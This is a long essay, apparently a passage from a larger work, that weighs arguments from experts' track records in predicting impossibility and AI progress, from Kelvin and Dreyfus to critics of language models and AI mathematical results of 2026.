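Most lists of bad predictions quote the physicist Lord Kelvin as saying "Heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible," and usually date the remark to 1895. Nobody seems to have traced it to anything he wrote. In an 1896 letter declining to join the Aeronautical Society, he wrote that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith" in any aerial navigation except ballooning. He went further in a 1902 newspaper interview, saying that no aeroplane would ever be practically successful. Kelvin was still wrong, but his letter expressed very low confidence in flying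 machines, and the popular quotation turns that into a claim that they are physically impossible.

The most instructive flight skeptic was Wilbur Wright, who knew as much about the problem as anyone alive. By his own account in 1908, he told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The two of them flew in 1903.

### The color of blood

Charles Richet made a version of Clarke's argument before Clarke did, in an 1895 defense of science against the charge of bankruptcy. One of his examples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, was a statement by Jean-Louis Prevost and Jean-Baptiste Dumas. In 1823, after failing to isolate the substance that colors blood, they wrote that their failure gave them "almost the certainty" that nobody would ever find it. Richet pointed out that scientists had isolated and analyzed hemoglobin some forty years later. He concluded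 only that it is unreasonable to say of any scientific question that we will *always* fail to answer it.

Prevost and Dumas were also making a track-record argument, based on their own failures. But before any invention first works, every attempt at it has failed. After 98 failures in 98 attempts, the rule of succession gives the next attempt a 1 in 100 chance of success, whether the invention is a flying machine or a perpetual motion machine. To distinguish between the two, one has to know why the attempts failed.

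### Dismissals that held up

In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine perpetual motion machines or solutions to the problems of squaring the circle, doubling the cube and trisecting the angle. It was right about all four. Physicists worked out the conservation of energy in the 1840s, and by 1882 mathematicians had proved that nobody can solve the three ancient geometry problems with a ruler and compass. The academicians were distinguished and many were elderly, so Clarke's law, taken literally, would have implied that they were probably wrong.

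Scientists have also been right to dismiss things that other scientists said they had already found:

- **N-rays.** The French physicist René Blondlot announced this new kind of radiation in 1903, and dozens of colleagues reported seeing its effects. The American physicist Robert Wood visited the laboratory, secretly took a vital prism out of the apparatus in the dark, and reported that the measurements carried on as before.
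- **Polywater.** Soviet chemists in the 1960s described a thick, syrupy form of water, which turned out to be water with impurities in it.
- **Cold fusion.** In 1989 two electrochemists in Utah said they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. Physicists objected that fusion on that scale should have released enough neutrons to kill them.

These three cases show that expert disbelief is often worth taking seriously. They are not quite a fair reply to Clarke, because the experts denied that somebody had done a thing, while Clarke was writing about experts who deny that it can ever be done. In 1977 the writer Isaac Asimov proposed the corollary that when the public rallies enthusiastically to an idea that distinguished elderly scientists reject, the scientists are probably right.

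Correct dismissals rarely make it into collections because no single event shows that they were right. Newcomb's doubts about powered flight became a story when the Wright brothers flew on December 17, 1903, but no such date will ever mark the failure of perpetual motion. A success can refute an undated claim that a technology will never work, but waiting cannot confirm it. A list of such claims that events have settled will therefore consist entirely of mistakes, however good the experts are. Grady's archive of AI forecasts has the same defect.

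The phrase "just before" has a similar explanation. If skeptics repeat a dismissal every year for fifty years and then somebody builds the thing, the last dismissal will always come less than a year before the breakthrough, and people will quote that one. Rutherford had been dismissing atomic energy since at least 1914, when he said that controlling the rate of radioactive decay, as people do in an H. G. Wells novel about atomic bombs, did not seem "at all promising." He was right about decay, but people later built atomic bombs by another method, so even a careful scorer could mark him right or wrong.

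Clarke and Russell both argue from chosen examples, which cannot show how often experts are wrong when they call something impossible. A fair count would take every claim that something cannot or will never happen from a fixed source, such as 40 years of addresses to the British Association, and check each one after 20 years and again after 50. It would also need to separate the different things people mean by "impossible."

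### Three meanings of "impossible"

| Meaning | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A known physical law forbids it | Perpetual motion | Still impossible |
| Nobody knows a way to do it | Rutherford on atomic power, 1933 | True at the time, but others found a way within a decade |
| It will not happen soon | Wilbur Wright on flight, 1901 | He did it two years later |

Most of the famous mistakes begin with the claim that nobody knows how to do something. That claim is often correct, and the mistake is to conclude that nobody ever will, as Prevost and Dumas did. Optimists can also get the timing wrong. In 1924 the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane thought that people would eventually release usable energy from atoms, but only after they had traveled to the moon. The first reactor came 27 years before the first moon landing.

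Claims based on a physical law have done better in these examples, provided that the law really covers the case. Newcomb's geometry did not cover his. Robert Millikan, the head of Caltech, was sure that nobody could do "titanic physical damage" with the atom. He relied on good measurements, which showed that only the heaviest elements release energy when they break up, and these make up less than 1% of all matter. But this did not rule out such damage. As Badash and colleagues observe, 1% of the earth's crust is a lot of material, and Millikan had also ignored the energy released when light elements fuse.

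No known law rules out human-level intelligence in a physical system, since human brains are physical systems. In a 2019 article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell asks what evidence could show that no arrangement of atoms outperforms the brain. He gives a separate answer to the claim that superintelligent AI is too far off to worry about. When to start preparing depends on how long the preparation takes, so nobody who saw an asteroid due in 2069 would wait until 2068. Neither reply mentions Rutherford, and both are better arguments than the story about him because they are about AI.

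The story can refute someone who is certain that a thing is impossible. How much it should move someone less certain depends on how sure they were, and a curt dismissal may not show that. If Anyone Builds It's *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* recounts that when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Fermi about the possibility of a chain reaction, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Rabi asked what that meant, and Fermi said there was a remote possibility, which he then put at 10%. "Nuts!" sounds like an expert blunder, but 10% may have been a good estimate, since about one in ten things given that probability should happen.

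The same is true of experts on AI. An expert who gives some development a 10% chance has already allowed for being wrong, as Newcomb was, so more stories about Newcomb are no reason to raise the figure to 50%. The stories also don't show when a development will happen. The time from dismissal to success was eight weeks for flight, nine years for a nuclear reactor and about forty years for hemoglobin, while perpetual motion still hasn't been achieved after 251 years.

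## The argument that critics of AI were always wrong

Since the 1950s, critics have named things that computers would never do, and computers have gone on to do many of them. Some people conclude from this record that today's critics are probably wrong too. In August 2026, OpenAI's models solved ten open problems in mathematics for about $2,000 of computation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that math "used to be strangely hard" for large language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots, and that people used to gloat about it.

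A single critic who was right refutes "always," so a better version of the argument omits that word. Critics of neural networks keep naming tasks that networks cannot do. Networks have usually gone on to do them, often within a year or two, and the critics have named new tasks instead of changing their theory. The cause of those successes, more computation and better training, is still at work, so anyone who announces a new limit should explain why it will last longer than the old ones. Unlike many track-record arguments, this version includes a mechanism and a reason to think it still operates. Its weak point is the claim that networks "usually" succeed, because nobody has counted the critics who were right.

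Critics also reason from track records. In 1950 the computing pioneer Alan Turing listed claims that no machine could be kind, fall in love or enjoy strawberries and cream. People seldom gave reasons for these claims, and he suspected they were generalizing from the thousands of machines they had seen, each ugly and useful for only one narrow purpose.

### Three kinds of criticism

People often lump together three kinds of criticism that it would take different events to refute:

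- **No machine can do X.** A single success refutes this, whatever method produced it.
- **This method will not do X.** Only a success by the same method refutes this. If a different method succeeds, the critic may have been right.
- **The present program is not worth its cost.** To judge this, one has to compare what the money bought with what it could have bought elsewhere. A breakthrough thirty years later doesn't settle it.

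Some famous objections to AI don't predict what machines will be unable to do. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a man who knows no Chinese could sit in a room and produce perfect Chinese answers by following written instructions, so a computer that does the same need not understand anything. He accepted that a machine might behave exactly like a person, which means that no achievement of AI counts against his argument. Searle also thought that programmers of his day, who attached labels like "red" and "block" to symbols, were mistaking the labels for understanding. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) infers from these remarks a prediction that the programmers' approach would fail, and judges that prediction correct.

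### Dreyfus and the ten-year-old

In the 1960s most AI researchers wrote programs that manipulated symbols according to explicit rules, an approach now called symbolic AI. Its best-known critic was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) described a recurring pattern of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties." One program proved 38 of the 52 logic theorems its makers tried it on. Its successor solved the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, but in 1962 one of its makers admitted that most of the problems in organizing such programs were at least partly unsolved. Work on machine translation began well with mechanical dictionaries, but ten years and about $16 million later it had not produced good translations.

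That is a track-record argument, but Dreyfus also offered an explanation. When someone bets on a horse race, the horse's age, jockey and past results usually matter most, but occasionally the deciding fact is that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner, or that the horse is allergic to goldenrod. People keep such possibilities at the edge of their attention without listing them. A program that has to examine each one explicitly will never finish, but if it ignores them it will sometimes miss what matters. Dreyfus thought the same problem arose with language, where each word's meaning depends on the words around it.

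Hubert Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities by how well a digital computer could handle them. He expected progress in logic and simple games, but he put chess and go in a group that was "amenable to only a small extent" and called everyday language "totally intractable." He extended the argument in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, saying that researchers had simply assumed that everything people know can be turned into facts and rules.

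Dreyfus's criticism of symbolic AI has held for six decades. No program built from handwritten rules has come close to ordinary conversation, and the systems that can converse learned from enormous numbers of examples. Armstrong and colleagues say Dreyfus was "not only often right, but right for the right reasons." But he also wrote that "the boundary is near" for digital computers, and that going further would take an entirely different sort of machine. He was wrong about that, because today's language models run on digital computers.

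He mistakenly treated the machine and the method as the same thing. He quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon, who had wondered about a computer that would naturally work with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities." That is a fair description of a neural network, which programmers can simulate on an ordinary digital computer.

In 1965 Dreyfus wrote, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess." In the most popular story about him, he instead declared that no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old at chess, and then a computer beat him. The ten-year-old in the story was a real novice who beat a program by Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon in 35 moves in October 1960, when admirers were saying that machines already played well. Dreyfus did lose to a newer program, Mac Hack, in 1967. Seymour Papert of MIT arranged the game. He also drafted a long rebuttal, *The Artificial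 Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, with a chapter entitled "Liars?" on Dreyfus's charges against Simon.

Dreyfus's description of the programs of 1965 was out of date in less than two years. The story has some basis, though, because he did suggest that a program relying on rules of thumb would eventually run into limits of principle, since what counts as "danger" to a piece depends on everything else on the board. But he granted that a machine could in principle use brute force to work through every possible game. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by simulating millions of possible plays every second, according to the Science History Institute's *Thinking Machines*. The victory refuted Dreyfus's low expectations for computer chess, but it did little to show that a program could judge a position as a person does.

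This case is also awkward for anyone who trusts experts because of their record. Armstrong and colleagues point out that readers in 1965 had good reasons to ignore Dreyfus. He was an outsider with no training in the field, and he contradicted nearly everyone who had any. Yet the insiders did not forecast better than he did.

### Translation, robots and money

In 1966 ALPAC, a committee of American scientists, told the government agencies funding machine translation that it was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. There was no shortage of human translators, and the committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation." It recommended spending on basic linguistics and on tools to help translators.

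How long that held depends on what "useful" means. In 1970 the US Air Force began using a system called Systran to get the gist of Russian documents, and from 1977 a Canadian system translated weather bulletins, which repeat a small vocabulary. Readable translation of almost any text took until about 2016, when Google switched its service to neural networks. The report looks sound as advice on how to spend money in 1966, since the rule-based methods of the day led to little beyond these narrow uses.

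The linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had gone further in 1960. He asked how a machine could translate "the box was in the pen" in a story about a child looking for his toy box. A reader knows that a box won't fit inside a writing pen, so the word must mean a playpen. Bar-Hillel said that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer work this out. Translation programs kept getting his sentence wrong for half a century, but current language models handle it easily. He was right that translation requires knowledge of the world, but wrong that no imaginable program could work out what "pen" meant.

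In 1973, Britain's Science Research Council published a survey of AI by the applied mathematician James Lighthill. He concluded that no part of the field had produced "the major impact that was then promised." He blamed the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities multiplies with each step a program looks ahead. If a chess player has about 30 legal moves each turn, looking six turns ahead means considering about 30⁶, or 729 million, sequences. Lighthill approved of industrial automation and computer models of the brain. He mainly criticized the work meant to link them, especially the general-purpose robot, which he called a mirage in a televised debate that year.

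Lighthill's complaint about broken promises was accurate. The British government cut most of its support for AI and did not restore it on a large scale until 1983. The combinatorial explosion was a poor basis for predicting progress in chess, because faster computers and better ways to discard bad moves made deep searches practical within 25 years. Fifty-three years after his report, there is still no general-purpose household robot on sale that would prove him wrong.

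Criticism about cost can also be self-fulfilling. If a committee says that a field has no prospects and its funding then stops, the committee is partly responsible for the lack of progress over the next decade. ALPAC and Lighthill may therefore look better than they deserve. Nobody can settle whether they were right by checking what happened afterward, because that doesn't show what would have happened if the funding had continued.

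### What *Perceptrons* proved

In 1969 Papert and Marvin Minsky, another leader of symbolic AI, published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of the simple neural networks of the time. The book may be the clearest example of critics being right about one thing and wrong about a closely related one.

A perceptron with two inputs multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs 1 if the sum is greater than a threshold. Otherwise it outputs 0. Suppose we want it to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. With weights *a* and *b* and threshold *t*, it has to meet four conditions:

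| Inputs | Required output | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ *t* |
| 1, 0 | 1 | *a* > *t* |
| 0, 1 | 1 | *b* > *t* |
| 1, 1 | 0 | *a* + *b* ≤ *t* |

The two middle rows give *a* + *b* > 2*t*. Since *t* is at least 0, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *a* + *b* > *t*. This contradicts the last row, so no weights will work, however long anyone trains the machine.

Minsky and Papert's own theorems, published in 1969, covered more powerful machines, which first ran a layer of fixed detectors over a picture and then took a weighted sum of their outputs. Such a machine can tell whether a picture has an odd number of black pixels only if at least one detector covers the entire picture. XOR is the same problem for a picture with two pixels. The machine also cannot tell whether a figure is all in one piece unless its detectors cover more and more pixels as pictures get larger. Because these results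 are theorems, they still hold.

An extra layer of adjustable units solves the problem. One unit fires when at least one input is 1, and another fires when both are. An output unit that fires when the first is on and the second is off computes XOR. Minsky and Papert knew that layered networks could do such things, but nobody had a good way to train them. In their book, they gave their "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" and invited others to confirm or reject it.

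Training was hard because a threshold unit's output jumps from 0 to 1. A tiny change to a weight usually leaves the output unchanged, so the trainer can't tell which way to adjust the weight. Replacing the jump with a smooth curve gives every small change a small effect. The trainer can then use the chain rule to calculate how each weight affects the final error, working backward from the output layer by layer. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made this method, backpropagation, famous in 1986, and XOR was one of the problems their networks learned.

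Minsky and Papert were not persuaded. In a new edition in 1988, they objected that success on tiny problems didn't show that the method would work on large ones. That objection was reasonable until deep networks began winning image-recognition contests by wide margins in 2012. Their conjecture lasted between 17 and 43 years, depending on how much evidence one requires to reject it.

People who cite *Perceptrons* as a great blunder are usually thinking of its conjecture, while those who defend it are usually thinking of its theorems. Scoring it as a single item therefore gives the wrong answer, whether the book is marked right or wrong.

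### Critics of language models

In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a careful case that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning, which they defined as a link between words and something outside language. In their thought experiment, two people on separate desert islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually cuts in and impersonates one of the islanders. It does well at small talk. But when a bear attacks the other islander and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus can't offer anything useful because it has never seen anything on land.

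Other critics were blunter. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in an interview that an object on a table obviously moves when you push the table, but that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. Two months later the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published the essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall." In March 2023 Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote in the New York Times about what they called the false promise of ChatGPT.

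| Critic | Claim | Test | Status now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller, 2020 | Training on form alone cannot teach meaning | Ask for advice in a new situation, as with the bear | Chatbots give sensible advice. The claim about meaning depends on the definition, and most chatbots no longer learn from text alone |
| LeCun, 2022 | No model will learn from text that objects move with the table | Ask what happens to the object | False. GPT-4 answered such questions easily about a year later |
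| Marcus, 2022 | Larger networks alone will not bring reliable understanding; AI also needs explicit symbols | See whether larger models become reliable | Models improved enormously but still make things up. Developers changed much besides size |
| Chomsky and co-authors, 2023 | Models may well misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" | Ask who is not talking to whom | Models read it correctly |
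| Chomsky and co-authors, 2023 | Models learn humanly impossible languages as easily as possible ones | Train models on both | Contradicted in 2024, when Julie Kallini and colleagues found that small models learned English more easily than scrambled versions of it |

LeCun's claim is the best example for people who say that critics are always wrong, because it was precise, used the word "never," and was proved wrong almost at once. Aschenbrenner cites it in *Situational Awareness*. But developers soon train new models on text that discusses a famous example, so a fair test would use a case nobody has discussed, such as a cat sleeping on a suitcase that someone is wheeling through an airport. Current models pass such variations as well.

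Still, these failures should count for less than their number suggests. GPT-4 alone was enough to refute both LeCun's example and Chomsky's sentence, so those two are closer to one trial than to two. The claims also became famous partly because they failed. In 2022 plenty of people correctly predicted that language models would go on stating falsehoods with confidence, but people rarely compile lists of predictions like that.

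Words like "truly" and "genuinely" cause the opposite problem by making a claim impossible to test. Marcus (2023), in *Math is hard*, wrote that however much data developers train them on, language models "still don't truly understand multiplication." His evidence was good. A model with two billion parameters still got many products wrong after training on 50 million arithmetic examples, which a pocket calculator never does. But if a later model gets every product right, he can still say that it doesn't truly understand multiplication, and readers can't tell whether the claim has failed.

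### The mathematical results of 2026

Mathematics is a harder test of the critics' claims than small talk is, because a proof of an open problem can't have been in the training data and a computer can check it.

In July 2025 several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top high school students worldwide. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), mathematicians who had dismissed such models as too error-prone then began to try them. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which says roughly that for many optimization problems it is infeasible to find even a slightly better approximation than the standard one. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the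 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude.

Anyone who said that AI would never prove an important new theorem was wrong. Some critics made a subtler claim, that AI only recombines existing human work. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward the Unique Games Conjecture for years. She found the paper horribly written, but said that it "invents a completely new bizarre code." In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer reports that a favorite trick of his appeared in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart." That is recombination, but he called the solutions deeply creative. Human mathematicians also work this way, so a critic who dismisses recombination would have to dismiss a lot of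 human mathematics.

These are still chosen examples, and a company that wants to impress people will choose good ones. After the ten solutions in August, an analyst in the newsletter Understanding AI noted that OpenAI had also tried problems it failed to solve, including some of the Millennium Prize problems, and guessed that its success rate was at most 1% to 5%. The clearest available basis for a success rate was a benchmark of 50 open problems maintained by the research group Epoch AI. AI systems had solved three of them, mostly among the less interesting ones.

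Ranking problems by a rule that ignores whether they were solved avoids this difficulty. The failures stay on the list and nobody can swap in easier problems, so the share solved is meaningful. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, so the annual rate rose by a factor of at least 68.

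Among the top 300 problems in the count, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found a similar share, 78 of 372, in OpenAI's October release (*On mass-produced math*). These shares are some evidence against the suspicion that AI is mostly good at finding counterexamples, which a machine might do by trying enough cases.

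Other lists give other shares:

| Problems | How somebody chose them | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's benchmark | As a test for AI | 3 of 50 (6%) by August |
| OpenAI's October attempts | OpenAI posed them to its model | 372 of about 4,000 (9%), some only in part |
| ProofAtlas's top 500 | Language models ranked them by importance | 90 of 500 (18%) in the October release |
| djbinder's top 100 | Papers mention them most often | 32 of 100 in six months |

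These figures cover different periods, and OpenAI's attempts are only one company's, so they don't contradict each other. I would trust the ProofAtlas figure least as a test, if only because ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) dates its current edition to October 6, the day of OpenAI's release, and OpenAI's own models helped rank the problems. djbinder's ranking is much harder to bias because mathematicians wrote most of the papers behind it before any AI could solve such problems.

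Even with a fixed list of problems, someone has to check what "solved" means. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" on the site between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but that some of the solutions had been published years earlier. The evaluation group METR, in *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), counted solutions to problems on older lists, such as David Hilbert's and Steve Smale's, and called even this a crude measure.

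The October and November results also show how quickly evidence of failure can become outdated. In August it was fair to say that OpenAI's models had failed at the Millennium problems. One of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was solved three months later.

### Search, tools and proof checkers

Critics reply that they were talking about language models alone, while the systems that succeed today combine language models with search, calculators, computer code and proof checkers such as Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify step by step. On this view, the successes support people like Marcus, who had said for years that neural networks needed help from explicit symbols.

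This is a legitimate defense of a claim about method. If the system succeeded because of the added parts, then the critic who said that the network alone would fail was right. Judging the critic's claim therefore requires knowing what the added parts contributed.

A proof checker can make an unreliable system look reliable, even though it only accepts or rejects proofs. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt. After 500 attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. Without a checker, somebody would have to find about five correct proofs among 500 plausible ones. A success obtained this way would refute critics who said the model couldn't find the proof, but it would support those who called the model unreliable, because most of its attempts fail.

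The October results don't look like the product of 500 attempts each. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, a single agent produced almost all of them from a single prompt. Leech and colleagues put the average at about three hours of ordinary computation per result, which they think rules out the huge teams of agents OpenAI had used before. Only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. For the ten problems in August, the model wrote its arguments before translating them into Lean, so Lean confirmed proofs the model had already found.

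Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, objected that OpenAI had published almost nothing about how it built the system, which might have been trained on many machine-checked proofs. If so, Lean could have been essential to training even though the final run did not use it. Nobody outside OpenAI can currently verify this. But a network that was trained with a proof checker and now writes proofs without one is still a neural network, and it is hard to see it as the hybrid that Marcus said would be necessary.

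Marcus (2026) made a different point in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stressing that an exceptionally talented mathematician had guided the model for months and that, as far as he could tell, current AI could not have done it alone. This is a fair correction to anyone who thinks Alpöge typed in one request, but it doesn't apply to most of the October results.

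How well the reply works therefore depends on what the critic said originally:

- Marcus's claim that larger networks *alone* would not become reliable survives, since nobody has tested it. Developers kept changing other things at the same time.
- Bender and Koller's claim about training on form alone also survives, but it no longer describes most of the systems in use, which learn from pictures and from people's ratings too.
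- LeCun's claim about the table gets no help at all. The models that answered his question needed neither search nor a proof checker.
- "AI will never do original mathematics" gets no help either, because it was about AI in general. To add "without tools" now would be to make a new claim.

A critic can keep a claim true by narrowing it to a method that developers no longer use by itself, but the narrower claim is of little use for predicting what AI will do. Dreyfus, for example, was right for sixty years about programs made of handwritten rules, but someone who relied on him to forecast what computers would do would have missed nearly every important development.

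The record therefore justifies strong doubt when a critic goes from "this method fails" to "no digital computer will ever succeed," as Dreyfus and Bar-Hillel both wrongly did. Critics who object only to a method or its cost, as ALPAC did, can also be wrong, as LeCun was about training on text, but the record is a poor reason to dismiss them all. One such criticism, which Marcus made in October, is still unresolved. He allowed that OpenAI's system might be a step toward AGI, but thought it might equally have "no generality whatsoever" outside fields where a computer can check the answers. Hundreds of correct proofs don't settle the question, because they all come from such a field.

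## The argument that AI forecasters always promise too much

In 1957 Herbert Simon told a meeting of operations researchers that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and would write music that critics thought had considerable aesthetic value. He also predicted that within ten years most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them. Simon wrote the talk with Allen Newell. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints much of it.

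People who distrust AI forecasts often argue that researchers have been announcing dates for seventy years and the dates keep passing without the predicted advances, so today's dates are probably too early as well. The best version of this argument also includes a cause. Optimists are still more likely to go into AI, and bold promises still attract money and press coverage.

### Simon's score

The chess prediction is the easiest to grade. Deep Blue won in 1997, forty years after the talk rather than the predicted ten. Verdicts on the other three depend heavily on who grades them.

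| Prediction | Generous grading | Strict grading |
|---|---|---|
| Chess champion | 1997 | 1997 |
| Important theorem | 1996 | 2026, or later if the computer must also think of the theorem |
| Music of aesthetic value | Already true in 1957 | Depends on which critics one asks |
| Most psychological theories | By 1967, according to Simon | Never |

Simon graded his own predictions generously. When Stewart (1994), in *Herbert A. Simon*, asked about them, he answered that everything except chess had come true within the ten years. For music he relied on the *Illiac Suite* and a later computer cantata, which he had played to several professional musicians without saying what they were, and which they found aesthetically interesting. But he had mentioned in the 1957 talk itself that the ILLIAC computer was composing music and that a competent judge found it interesting, so by that standard the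 music prediction had already come true when he made it.

A generous grader might date the theorem to October 10, 1996. *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* reports that on that day a program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that people had failed to settle. But when Colton reviewed the candidates some years later in *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics*, he found that no computer had both discovered and proved a theorem that mathematicians accepted as important. The proofs of October 2026 are important, but people had already stated many of those conjectures.

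Simon never gave up on his forecasts. In an email exchange (Rapaport and Simon 1998), he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. He had a better excuse for chess than for the rest. In 1994 he told Stewart that he had expected a huge increase in work on computer chess, which never came, and that the chess forecast would take forty years to come true instead of ten. Deep Blue won in 1997, forty years after he made the forecast.

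### How typical was Simon?

Muehlhauser (2016) read several histories of AI for the foundation Open Philanthropy and looked up many famous forecasts in their original sources. He concluded that hype about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people often exaggerate how much there was.

Some forecasts were as bold as their reputation. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would take over the most difficult problems of science in 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date to 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

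Other predictions look different in context. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do." In the same passage he expected people to keep the jobs where they had the greatest advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. He was wrong about what machines would be able to do, but his forecast of who would still be employed was decent.

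Another often-cited forecast comes from a 1970 article in *Life*, which quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it. The reporter also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald," so his notes may have been unreliable, and Minsky may never have made the forecast.

Muehlhauser's best evidence is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. They were asked when computers would reach adult human intelligence:

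- 27% said within 20 years
- 32% said in 20 to 50 years
- 42% said in more than 50 years

So most of them named a period that ended by 2022, which was too early. But nearly three quarters thought it would take more than 20 years, much longer than in the best-known quotations from that time. The survey came late in the boom, when some researchers had already been disappointed, so it may understate how optimistic researchers were in 1960.

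The early years also had prominent doubters. In 1963 Claude Shannon wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future," if they ever came. At a panel discussion in 1961, John McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce of Bell Labs that progress would be fast. Pierce, who later chaired the ALPAC committee on machine translation, asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

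Muehlhauser guesses that, as an outsider at the time, he would have sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40 hours of study. Armstrong and colleagues are less confident that a careful outsider could have known whom to believe. They studied the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which launched AI as a field. The organizers hoped for significant progress in a single summer. The proposal turned out to be wildly inaccurate, but Armstrong and colleagues think it would have seemed the most reliable estimate available, because the organizers were the leading people in the field and there was not yet a record of failed AI forecasts to cast doubt on theirs.

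Researchers learned from that record, and for about twenty years most people in the field promised very little about human-level AI. In a collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined, only three individual predictions of human-level AI date from between 1971 and 1992. When companies began investing heavily in expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules, senior researchers held a panel in 1984 to warn that inflated expectations could bring on an "AI winter." These cautious researchers are a counterexample to the claim that AI forecasters always promise too much, but a list of famous promises leaves them out.

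### Is human-level AI always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tried to replace the anecdotes with data. Two researchers searched the literature on their behalf and collected 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which were about when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each of these to one date. If a forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if a forecaster named a year with a 50% chance, he took that year.

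The predicted dates varied widely, often by fifty years, so most of them must be wrong by decades whatever happens. The paper also tested two popular jokes about AI forecasters. It found no support for the joke that they predict AI just in time to save themselves from death, since only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The other joke, that AI is always about twenty years away, had some support. Of the 62 predictions labeled "expert," 21 were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the 33 labeled "non-expert."

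The paper concluded that experts were no different from anybody else. This became its most quoted finding, and it rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. The column they had apparently used recorded *how* each person reached the prediction, and "expert authority" was one of the options. An AI researcher who used a model would thus have counted as a non-expert. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error, and Armstrong redid the comparison with better categories:

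| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

Researchers who had chosen to work on AGI expected it soonest, along with the futurists, while other AI researchers were more cautious. Each group is small, and we can't tell from this difference who was right.

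Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 forecasts whose dates had already passed looked much like the rest, with a similar number predicting human-level AI in about twenty years. They took this as a sign that newer forecasts might suffer from the same faults. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because how far ahead a forecast looks doesn't show whether it is right. If human-level AI arrives in 2032, a forecast of "in twenty years" was wrong by half a century when made in 1960 but exactly right when made in 2012. The database, like Grady's archive, also could not contain any successes, because nobody had built human-level AI by 2012.

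Grace's group, AI Impacts, removed duplicates, survey results and entries that weren't about general AI from the database, which left 65 predictions. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives 2037 as the median year by which these forecasters thought human-level AI was more likely than not. Most of the forecasts are therefore not due yet, and after the mathematical results of 2026 it would be odd to score them as failures already.

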